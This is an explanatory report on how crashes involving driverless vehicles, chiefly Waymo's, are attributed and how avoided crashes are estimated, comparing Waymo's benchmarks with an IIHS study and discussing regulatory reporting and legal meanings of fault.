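# Attributing crashes to autonomous vehicles and crediting the crashes they prevent

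## What it means to say that a crash was prevented

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Several companies run such vehicles on American streets, and most of the public data about their safety concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. To assess that safety, analysts attribute the crashes that happen, which means working out whose conduct caused each one, and estimate how many crashes did not happen because a machine was driving instead of a person. The estimate depends on a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened if one thing, in this case the driver, had been different. Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

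### One junction, three versions

In a hypothetical example, a driverless car approaches a junction on a green light at 35 mph, the posted limit. An oncoming van turns left across its path when the car is 26 metres away. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 17.5 metres to stop once the brakes take hold.

In one version, the car starts to brake a second after the van moves. By then it has covered nearly 16 metres, and it hits the side of the van at about 22 mph. In another, it starts to brake after half a second and stops with less than a metre to spare. In the last, the car's sensors detect the van creeping forward several seconds earlier, and the car slows gently to 20 mph. It is still some 40 metres away when the van turns, and the van clears the junction without the passenger noticing.

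A crash produces records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order (SGO). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. They have five days to do so if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes, chiefly those with damage likely to exceed $1,000, go into monthly reports. There may also be a police report and an insurance claim.

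The emergency stop produces no federal report because there was no collision. If a driver behind swerved to miss the stopped car and hit a lamp post, the company would have to report that crash, since its vehicle's braking allegedly contributed. NHTSA declined to add new types of incident when it answered public comments on the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It wrote that reports of near misses or "successful automated interventions" would increase the burden on industry.

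California is a partial exception. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that add reports of hard braking. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the threshold as a speed loss of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road posted at 35 mph or more. The stop at the junction meets all of these conditions. But the braking rule applies only to vehicles under a testing permit, so the same stop by a car in commercial service generates no report. For companies that must file a report, California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has fields for the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and closing speed,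 and the speed lost. These details describe the stop but don't establish whether a human driver would have hit the van.

The early slowdown leaves no evidence that a regulator, insurer or police officer will see. The company may have sensor logs of the drive, but no one would have a reason to check them after the car passes through a junction without incident. California requires deployed vehicles to have a data recorder, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a device that records the state of the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision.

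After the slowdown, the car drove on without a crash, and the distance was added to the fleet's total mileage. Avoided crashes can then be counted as fewer crashes than expected over a great many miles. The SGO provides crash reports for that calculation, but NHTSA does not collect fleet mileage under it. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, not a basis for comparing technologies.

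### The vehicles and the units

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle. The systems discussed here are Level 4 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular area or range of weather, and nobody has to stand ready to take over. Companies also test these vehicles with a supervising driver on board, so analysts separately count driverless miles, which are driven with no human in the driver's seat. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that many of the cars have no rider either. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.

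A crash involvement is one vehicle's part in one crash. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash but two involvements. The distinction matters because a company counts only its own vehicles' crashes and miles, whereas official statistics for human drivers cover both cars in a collision. Waymo cites national figures of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes and 10.5 million crashed vehicles in 2022.

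### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about driverless cars often mix up three questions: who was responsible for a crash, how many crashes a fleet avoided over some period, and whether a particular crash was avoided.

The number of crashes a fleet prevented does not depend on who was at fault in the crashes it had. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes in a year, all of them the fault of other drivers. If human drivers would also have had ten crashes over the same miles, the fleet prevented none. Another fleet might be at fault in all ten of its crashes, on miles where human drivers would have had a hundred. That fleet prevented ninety crashes, though its owner is still responsible for the ten it caused.

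Teoh and colleagues assessed both responsibility and crash rates. They read the narratives that companies had filed under the SGO from July 2021 to December 2024 and identified 159 involvements of Level 4 vehicles that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. The Level 4 vehicle was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 23 of them. Waymo's driverless vehicles had such involvements at a per-mile rate 68% lower than the rate of police-reported involvements for human drivers in the same areas and years. Neither result implies the other. A fleet could be to blame for a small share of its crashes and still have a high crash rate, for instance if it braked in ways that led other drivers to run into it.

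Waymo's published totals include every collision that meets its criteria, regardless of who was at fault, because Waymo considers fault a legal determination.

### The but-for test

Lawyers commonly begin an inquiry into causation with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the version of the junction scene that ends in a crash, the van's turn and the car's slow braking are both causes in this sense, because removing either one would have prevented the collision. The test is therefore not enough to determine who is responsible, and a court goes on to consider whose conduct fell below what the law expects.

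An automated system prevented a crash if the crash would have happened without the system. Applying this test means assuming that someone else was driving the car, and the result depends on who that driver is.

Whether the system prevented a crash in the emergency stop depends on which human driver it is compared with. At the same speed and in the same place, a person who brakes within about half a second also stops in time, so compared with that driver the system prevented no crash. It did prevent one compared with someone who takes a full second and hits the van at 22 mph, or someone who takes a second and a half, perhaps after glancing at a phone, and hits it at about 32 mph. These comparisons assume that the human driver would have reached the junction at 35 mph at that very moment. A cautious driver might have slowed early, and the van driver might have waited on seeing a face behind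 the windscreen.

### How a total can be sound when no single case is known

It is still possible to estimate how many crashes a whole fleet avoided. Suppose human drivers in a certain city have four injury-crash involvements per million miles, and a driverless fleet covers 10 million miles there. At the human rate, the fleet would have 40 involvements. If it has eight, the estimate is 32 avoided. Luck is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, because if the fleet's underlying rate were the same as the human one, the chance of eight or fewer involvements would be roughly one in a billion under the Poisson distribution, the usual statistical model for rare independent events.

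Nobody can identify which 32 crashes were prevented, though. Under human driving, each mile would have carried a small chance of a crash, and we can't tell on which miles one would have happened. Similarly, a vaccine trial can establish that the vaccine prevented about 90 infections, but not which recipients would otherwise have fallen ill.

The 32 prevented crashes are also a net figure. Some of the eight crashes that did happen may be new ones that human drivers would not have had, as when an autonomous car stops suddenly for a plastic bag and the driver behind hits it. If all eight were new, the fleet avoided 40 crashes and added eight, and if none were, it avoided 32 and added none. The crash rate is the same in both cases, though people hurt in a new kind of crash may take little comfort from the net reduction.

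The one-in-a-billion figure rules out only luck as an explanation. If the rate of four per million came from more dangerous streets than the fleet uses, or from a different definition of an injury crash, then the 40 is wrong, and so is the 32 calculated from it. Most of the serious disputes about avoided crashes are about that human rate, the benchmark.

### Choosing the reference driver

Estimating how many crashes a system prevented and judging whether it prevented a particular crash both require a reference driver, the human driver to whom the analyst compares the system. Four candidates for this driver appear repeatedly in research and law.

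| Reference driver | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Local average driver | Does the fleet crash less than the people who drive in the same places now? |
| Driver of a newer car | Does the advantage remain when the human also has recent safety equipment? |
| Attentive, unimpaired driver | Would a sober person watching the road have avoided the crash? |
| Careful and competent driver | Does the system drive as well as the law expects a person to drive? |

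Waymo uses the local average driver as the benchmark for its headline figures because it wants to measure the effect on the status quo, as earlier researchers did for electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a deployment "safe". They think it is equally legitimate for researchers to compare autonomous vehicles with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive.

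The other comparisons use a higher standard and are harder to carry out. Drivers of the latest vehicles perform better than drivers as a whole, partly because of what their cars can do. Waymo uses a model called NIEON to simulate how an attentive, unimpaired driver would respond in individual conflicts. A crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate, because people drift in and out of that state and no one records how many miles they drive in it.

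*Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, requires the government to frame its principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also has a separate aim, that using these vehicles should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if its cars drove impeccably but drew most of their passengers from buses, because the extra traffic might still add crashes.

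The standard was disputed before it became law. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists three options that the Law Commissions had put forward: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The department now proposes to require the vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, which it considers a higher standard than the average driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on June 24, 2026. According to UN News (2026), the regulation similarly requires vehicles to match or exceed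 a competent human driver.

The Department for Transport defines the legal standard through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and has declined to set a numerical target. British deployments are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and officials must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before its collision figures are available. An examiner may be able to judge whether a car drives carefully and competently, but nobody can yet calculate how many crashes it avoided compared with a careful and competent driver.

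### The kinds of evidence

Analysts draw on six main kinds of evidence:

- Crash rates, compared with a human benchmark over the same distance, give an estimate of how many crashes a fleet avoided.
- Crash narratives, video and police findings bear on who was responsible for a crash that happened.
- Liability claims show how often other people demanded payment from a vehicle's owner or insurer for damage or injury.
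- Reconstructions of past human crashes allow engineers to put the automated system in a driver's place and replay the event.
- Simulated human drivers allow the reverse, a replay of the automated vehicle's own conflicts with a model of a person at the wheel.
- Near misses, and takeovers by test drivers, offer traces of harm that came close and did not occur.

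## Estimating avoided crashes from crash rates

The usual way to estimate how many crashes a fleet avoided is to compare its crash rate with a human benchmark. The analyst chooses a kind of crash, counts the fleet's involvements in it, finds out how far the fleet drove, and works out how many involvements human drivers would have had over the same distance. Subtraction then gives the avoided crashes:

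avoided crashes = (benchmark rate × fleet miles) − observed involvements

Waymo publishes this calculation on its safety data hub, a web page it updates as NHTSA releases new crash reports. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that Waymo knows exactly how often its vehicles crash, but human drivers don't report every crash. The estimate can change by hundreds of crashes depending on how an analyst builds the human benchmark.

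### Choosing and counting the crashes

Including scrapes and bumps, the most common crashes, would give the largest sample but make the fleet look worse than it is, because people seldom call the police about very light contact. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. More serious crashes are better recorded for both the fleet and human drivers, but they are rarer, so estimating their rates takes more miles.

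Waymo's headline figures cover crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo also used to compare crashes with any property damage. Waymo (2025) explained in release notes for the hub that the third amendment to the SGO, in force since June 2025, made this comparison impossible. A company must now report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage if its own vehicle struck something, but generally not if another vehicle struck it. No source of human crash data follows the same rule.

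Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt at any point in the sequence of events, inside or outside its vehicle. It leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its vehicle or in which the vehicle was properly parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. The total therefore excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post.

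Deciding which crashes to count sometimes takes judgement. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the path of a Waymo vehicle. The collision itself hurt nobody, but Waymo counted it because a police database would have recorded an injury in the sequence of events. In an October 2024 release, Waymo also began to include injuries of unknown severity, and it thanked two outside readers who had questioned the data.

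Finally, the analyst needs mileage data from the company. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other operators publish little or nothing, so almost all research on avoided crashes is about Waymo.

### Working the figure

Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury-crash involvements per million driverless miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. At the benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 1,023 involvements. Waymo had about 182, so an estimated 841 were avoided, a reduction of 82%. Applying the same calculation to each city's published rates shows how much each city contributes to the total.

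| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Benchmark rate per million | Expected | Observed | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 498 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 128 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 57 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes. Waymo's crash rate there is the same as its overall rate. The city's share of avoided crashes is so large because its benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's.

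The estimated reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the benchmark implies 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 observed and 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, set out the basic method, and the group's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) added the breakdown into eleven crash types.

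Research that doesn't use mileage gives some support to the intersection result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crashes that driverless vehicles had in 2021–2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. A language model classified the driverless crashes from the companies' written accounts, and some of Jang's checks could not rule out that its errors explained the gap. A comparison of shares also can't establish how many crashes a fleet avoided, but it does suggest that the fleets' advantage is greatest in this kind of crash, which is consistent with Waymo's figures.

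### How much of it could be luck

Even if the fleet and the roads stayed the same, the number of crashes would vary by chance from one period to the next. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of 182 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 157 to 210. Subtracting those limits from 1,023 gives a range of roughly 813 to 866 avoided crashes. The benchmark has little random error because it comes from billions of miles of human driving.

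Chance affected these estimates more when the fleet was small. Over 7.14 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. The same method gives a range of 11 to 19 avoided crashes.

The confidence interval at 271.3 million miles is misleadingly narrow because it is calculated as if the benchmark were exact. A 10% error in the benchmark would change the estimate of avoided crashes by about 102, nearly four times the margin for chance. But the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true rate for the whole reduction to disappear.

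### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The simplest benchmark mistake is comparing a company's crash involvements with an official count of crashes. The two counts differ because the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo illustrates the error with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. A driverless car then travels 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet, so its fleet has one crash per 100 miles. The fleet seems twice as dangerous, although each of the three vehicles traveled 100 miles before its crash.

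National figures for 2022 give a similar result, with about 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and an analyst who compared that with 1.9 would wrongly conclude that it crashed about 75% more often than people do. If the same error lowered Waymo's injury benchmark by a factor of 1.8, the estimate of avoided crashes would fall from 841 to about 386.

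Counting injured people would avoid the problem of units but create two new problems. The SGO records only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. A rate of injured people per mile would also fall as a fleet grew, even if its driving stayed the same, because more of its crashes would involve two of its own vehicles.

### Crashes that nobody reported

In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the benchmarks behind Waymo's figures from police-reported crashes. They counted only crashes involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which excluded freeways, and divided the count by the estimated distance such vehicles travel in each area.

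However, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for underreporting. Since police records would then contain 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the recorded number has to be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo's description of the correction implies this method, but the hub doesn't show the arithmetic.

Without the correction, the 1,023 expected crashes fall to about 696 and the avoided crashes to about 514. The reduction is then 74% instead of 82%. (If Waymo had merely added 32% to the police figure, removing the correction would leave about 593.)

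Some correction is justified because Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while human drivers with minor injuries may not report theirs. But 32% is a national estimate drawn from several sources, including insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the estimate and that underreporting may differ from place to place. Teoh and colleagues consider the approach reasonable but note that it assumes the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that companies do report.

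Airbag crashes offer a partial check on the correction's effect, because Waymo doesn't correct that benchmark. It still finds an 82% reduction, with about 80 crashes where human drivers would have had 437. The correction therefore can't be the main reason the percentage reduction is so large, but it greatly affects how many injury crashes Waymo can claim to have avoided.

### Matching the streets

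Human crash rates vary within a city, and a ride-hailing fleet doesn't spread its miles the way residents do. Suppose people drive 20 million miles a year downtown and have 160 crashes there, or eight per million miles. In the suburbs they drive 80 million miles and also have 160 crashes, or two per million. The citywide rate is 3.2 per million. A fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown should have a higher benchmark, because human drivers with the same mix would have 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 crashes per million.

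Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, applied this method to Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each one. They then averaged the rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's miles in it:

adjusted benchmark = sum over cells of (fleet miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total fleet miles

The adjustment raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. A higher benchmark favours Waymo, but the adjustment doesn't always raise it. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment lowered the benchmark for those miles. The benchmark rose as the service spread to the busier north-east of the city. For an early fleet confined to Chandler, a suburb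 of Phoenix, the adjustment made almost no difference.

Waymo adopted the method for its hub in October 2024. Across Waymo's cities at that time, the method raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles. If the effect were still 29%, removing the adjustment from the 2026 figures would reduce the estimate of avoided crashes from 841 to about 611. Removing the underreporting correction as well would reduce it to about 357, and the crash rate would still be 66% below the benchmark.

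Adjusting for location makes sense because the counterfactual is a person driving where the fleet drove. But the result is only as accurate as the maps of crashes and traffic behind it. Police reports sometimes give crash locations imprecisely, and the federal traffic data lack road-by-road counts for many local streets. Two streets in the same cell may also differ in risk, and Waymo may use one of them more than residents do.

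Crash rates also vary by time of day. In San Francisco, they are higher between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when Waymo did 40.5% of its driving and human drivers did 24.1% of theirs. Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for time of day alone would raise the city's injury benchmark by 5%. Waymo's hub doesn't make this adjustment because it uses annual average mileage data. The omission probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in San Francisco, although the adjustment for location may already account for some of the same risk.

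### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) accounted for underreporting by removing from the driverless record the crashes that a person would not have reported. They did not estimate how many human drivers' crashes were missing from police records.

The researchers began with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 because the vehicle was not on a public road, the automation was not engaged, or the event was not what they considered a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They excluded two more because the narratives were too incomplete to assess, which left 736.

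The three authors judged from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They disregarded damage to costly sensors, which a light impact can break, and the publicity that a car with a company's name on it attracts. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag had deployed. If two of the three agreed, they used that answer, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups to be conservative.

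Of these 159 involvements, 70 belonged to companies that had not published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, accounted for 50 of those. Waymo had the other 89, of which 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported involvements per million miles, so Waymo's driverless rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

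| Area | Waymo involvements | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it means very little. The overall human rate weights each city by its human traffic rather than by Waymo's miles, but this makes almost no difference. At each city's own rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crash involvements over Waymo's miles, and the ratio becomes 0.33. By this method, Waymo avoided about 128 police-reportable crashes.

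The study also compared types of crash. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below the human rate. They were rear-ended at a rate 40% below the human rate, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

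The coding is subjective, and the result depends on it. Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Had the researchers counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's rate would have matched the human rate at about 203 reportable involvements, which would mean the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they left out. That many errors seem unlikely, because the federal data showed some police involvement in only 16% of all the incidents they coded "no", compared with 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes".

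Jang repeated the exercise with a language model and a similar set of written criteria. The model classified 26.8% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's 64 involvements rose in the same proportion, the ratio would be about 0.39 instead of 0.32. Jang also found that adding irrelevant details to a narrative changed the model's answer in about 18% of cases, and that companies, which write the narratives, can omit facts that would make a crash reportable. For 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury, the model answered "no" and the narrative did not mention any injury.

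### Two crash rates for San Francisco

Waymo and IIHS disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found that human drivers had 1.27.

Multiplying Waymo's benchmarks by 0.68 removes their underreporting correction and brings them close to the IIHS rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The results are 1.33 for Phoenix and 1.69 for Los Angeles, compared with 1.33 and 1.73 from IIHS. The close match is partly luck, because Waymo's figures still include the adjustment for location. But in San Francisco the same step gives 4.56, which is 3.6 times the IIHS rate.

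The adjustment for location accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Most of the rest probably comes from the boundaries each group used. Waymo's benchmark is based on San Francisco County, the dense city at the tip of the peninsula. IIHS used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which also includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Before any adjustment for location, Chen and colleagues calculated 5.86 police-reported involvements per million miles for the county, compared with the IIHS rate of 2.40 for the wider area. For Phoenix, the equivalent figures are 4.31 and 4.63.

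Mileage estimates add further uncertainty. The federal figure that IIHS used for driving in the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which the researchers suspect may reflect a data error or a change in reporting. The human crash rate therefore fell by a quarter, even though the number of crashes barely changed.

The choice of area affects the number of avoided crashes much more than the percentage reduction. Waymo's figures for San Francisco imply a 90% reduction in injury crashes, or about six avoided per million miles. IIHS, which uses a stricter test of which crashes count, puts Waymo's rate at 0.31 per million miles. Its figures imply a 76% reduction, or about one avoided injury crash per million miles. Over the 82.4 million miles Waymo drove in the city through June 2026, the two estimates come to 498 and about 79 avoided injury crashes.

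The same pattern holds for all the cities combined. Weighted by Waymo's miles, the IIHS rates imply about 68 injury crashes for human drivers over the 50 million miles in the study. Waymo had 14, not counting seven in which the severity of any injury was unknown. The reduction is about 79%, close to Waymo's figure of 82%, but it amounts to only 1.1 avoided crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 on Waymo's hub.

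The county is the better match for estimating avoided crashes because Waymo's passengers were travelling mainly within the city, and a human driver would have taken them through city traffic. IIHS considers the wider region a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it, and county mileage without freeways would have required further assumptions. A company can fairly say that its vehicles have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, since two quite different methods agree on that. But IIHS's lower figure is a reason to be cautious about the claim of 841 avoided crashes, which depends much more on Waymo's benchmarks, especially the one for San Francisco.

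### What a good study should do

Researchers have agreed on a standard for studies that compare automated vehicles' crash records with those of human drivers. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out their recommendations; RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist grew out of a two-day meeting and is meant to guide researchers and help readers judge the quality of studies (IIHS, *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research*, 2024).

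Much of this advice concerns the problems described above. A study should define crashes in the same way for both groups, allow for differences in reporting, and match the roads and conditions as closely as the data permit. Where a choice is uncertain, it should use the option that gives the less favourable result. It should also report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. If one system averages 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000, both travel 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers do. But the first system's crash rate is 25% lower than the human rate, and the second's is 50% lower.

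Waymo's hub meets these recommendations well on location matching and openness. Anyone can download the list of crashes, the miles in each cell and a version of the benchmark without the underreporting correction. The hub's weak point is that correction, which adds hundreds of avoided crashes to the headline total and has no margin of error. The IIHS study handles reporting differences better, because it needs no estimate of unreported crashes, but it matches location less well, and neither source could match time of day.

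The Waymo and IIHS researchers who produced these estimates helped write the checklist, along with staff of Cruise, the reinsurer Swiss Re and universities, so it is not an outside audit of either estimate. Waymo published its own assessment of how far its methods conform to the checklist. The IIHS study provides independent analysis but relies on Waymo for the mileage and crash accounts.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) questioned the choice of reference driver, suggesting that Waymo's numbers might be less impressive if it compared itself only with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Public mileage data don't separate newer cars from older ones, so crash rates can't easily settle this, but insurance claims can. The hub also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues,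 provides freeway benchmarks.

A more basic complaint is about the public data. IIHS president David Harkey accepted in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the federal system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every narrative by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, and to record injuries on the scale police use.

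### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the benchmark implies, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few crashes, chance affects the estimate more, and the 95% range is roughly 49 to 57 crashes avoided. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. That is consistent with the current rates, which imply 0.8 crashes avoided per week at 4 million miles.

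Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a third of the time.

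At the same rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in no more than one, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since the chance of so few at that rate is about 2%. With two, the chance of so few would be about 6%, and the usual statistical test would not rule out that the fleet was no better than human drivers. Waymo's most serious category includes any fatal crashes and contains three crashes, so at most three of them were fatal, though Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report. For later comparisons, *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, calculates human fatal-crash rates for the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States.

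## Deciding who was responsible for a crash that happened

A crash rate includes every crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it. To decide who caused a particular crash, an analyst has to choose among several meanings of fault, and the choice can change which road user is found at fault.

### Five meanings of fault

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, when a plastic bag blows across the road and the car brakes hard. The driver behind, who is only 10 metres back and looking at a phone, brakes too late and hits the driverless car.

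| Meaning of fault | Question | Likely answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Who failed to take reasonable care, and in what proportion? | Mostly the driver behind, with a share for the company if the braking was unreasonable |
| Police citation | Whom did an officer cite for breaking a traffic law? | The driver behind, for following too closely |
| Striking vehicle | Which vehicle ran into the other? | The car behind |
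| Initiator | Whose action started the conflict? | The driverless car |
| Primary contributor | Whose conduct, in a reader's judgement, did most to bring the crash about? | Either, depending on how the account describes the braking |

Negligence is the only one of these that courts divide into percentages. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of it to the driver behind and 30% to the company, and the driver's own losses come to $20,000. In California or Arizona, the driver can recover $6,000 from the company. In Texas the driver recovers nothing, because state law bars a claimant who is more than half responsible. (A claim that the software was defective would fall under product liability, a separate body of law.)

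The striking vehicle is the easiest to identify, because only the geometry of the impact matters, but it is a poor guide to blame. A car that runs a red light may be the one that gets hit. Researchers who study collision avoidance prefer to separate the initiator, who starts the conflict, from the responder, who must react to it. The initiator may have done nothing wrong, as when a car brakes for a child. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to test how well Waymo's system responds to dangerous behaviour by human drivers.

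### Coding the primary contributor

When Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash narratives, they also recorded whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor, answering yes, maybe or no. These are the results for the driverless involvements that they counted as police-reportable:

| Company | Yes | Maybe | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5 | 5 | 54 | 64 |
| Cruise | 6 | 3 | 32 | 41 |

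The automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor in 16% of Waymo's involvements and 22% of Cruise's. With so few crashes, chance could easily produce that gap. Those ten Waymo involvements come to about one for every 5 million driverless miles, but Cruise published too little mileage data for the same calculation.

An automated vehicle can contribute to a crash without being the striking vehicle. Across all companies, including vehicles with a test driver, the automated vehicle was coded as the striking vehicle in one of five reportable crashes with cyclists, but as a primary or possible primary contributor in three.

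Requiring two of the three authors to agree protects against one reader's mistake but not against a one-sided account, because all three read the same text, written by the company whose vehicle had crashed. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and companies had redacted some entirely.

Jang found evidence that the wording matters. SGO reports include separate fields for the parts of each vehicle that made contact, and in 26 crashes these fields indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other one. A language model classified the same crashes from their narratives, with instructions to go by the geometry of the contact and ignore blame, and identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven. Human readers may do better than the model, but companies evidently tend to describe their vehicles as the ones that were hit.

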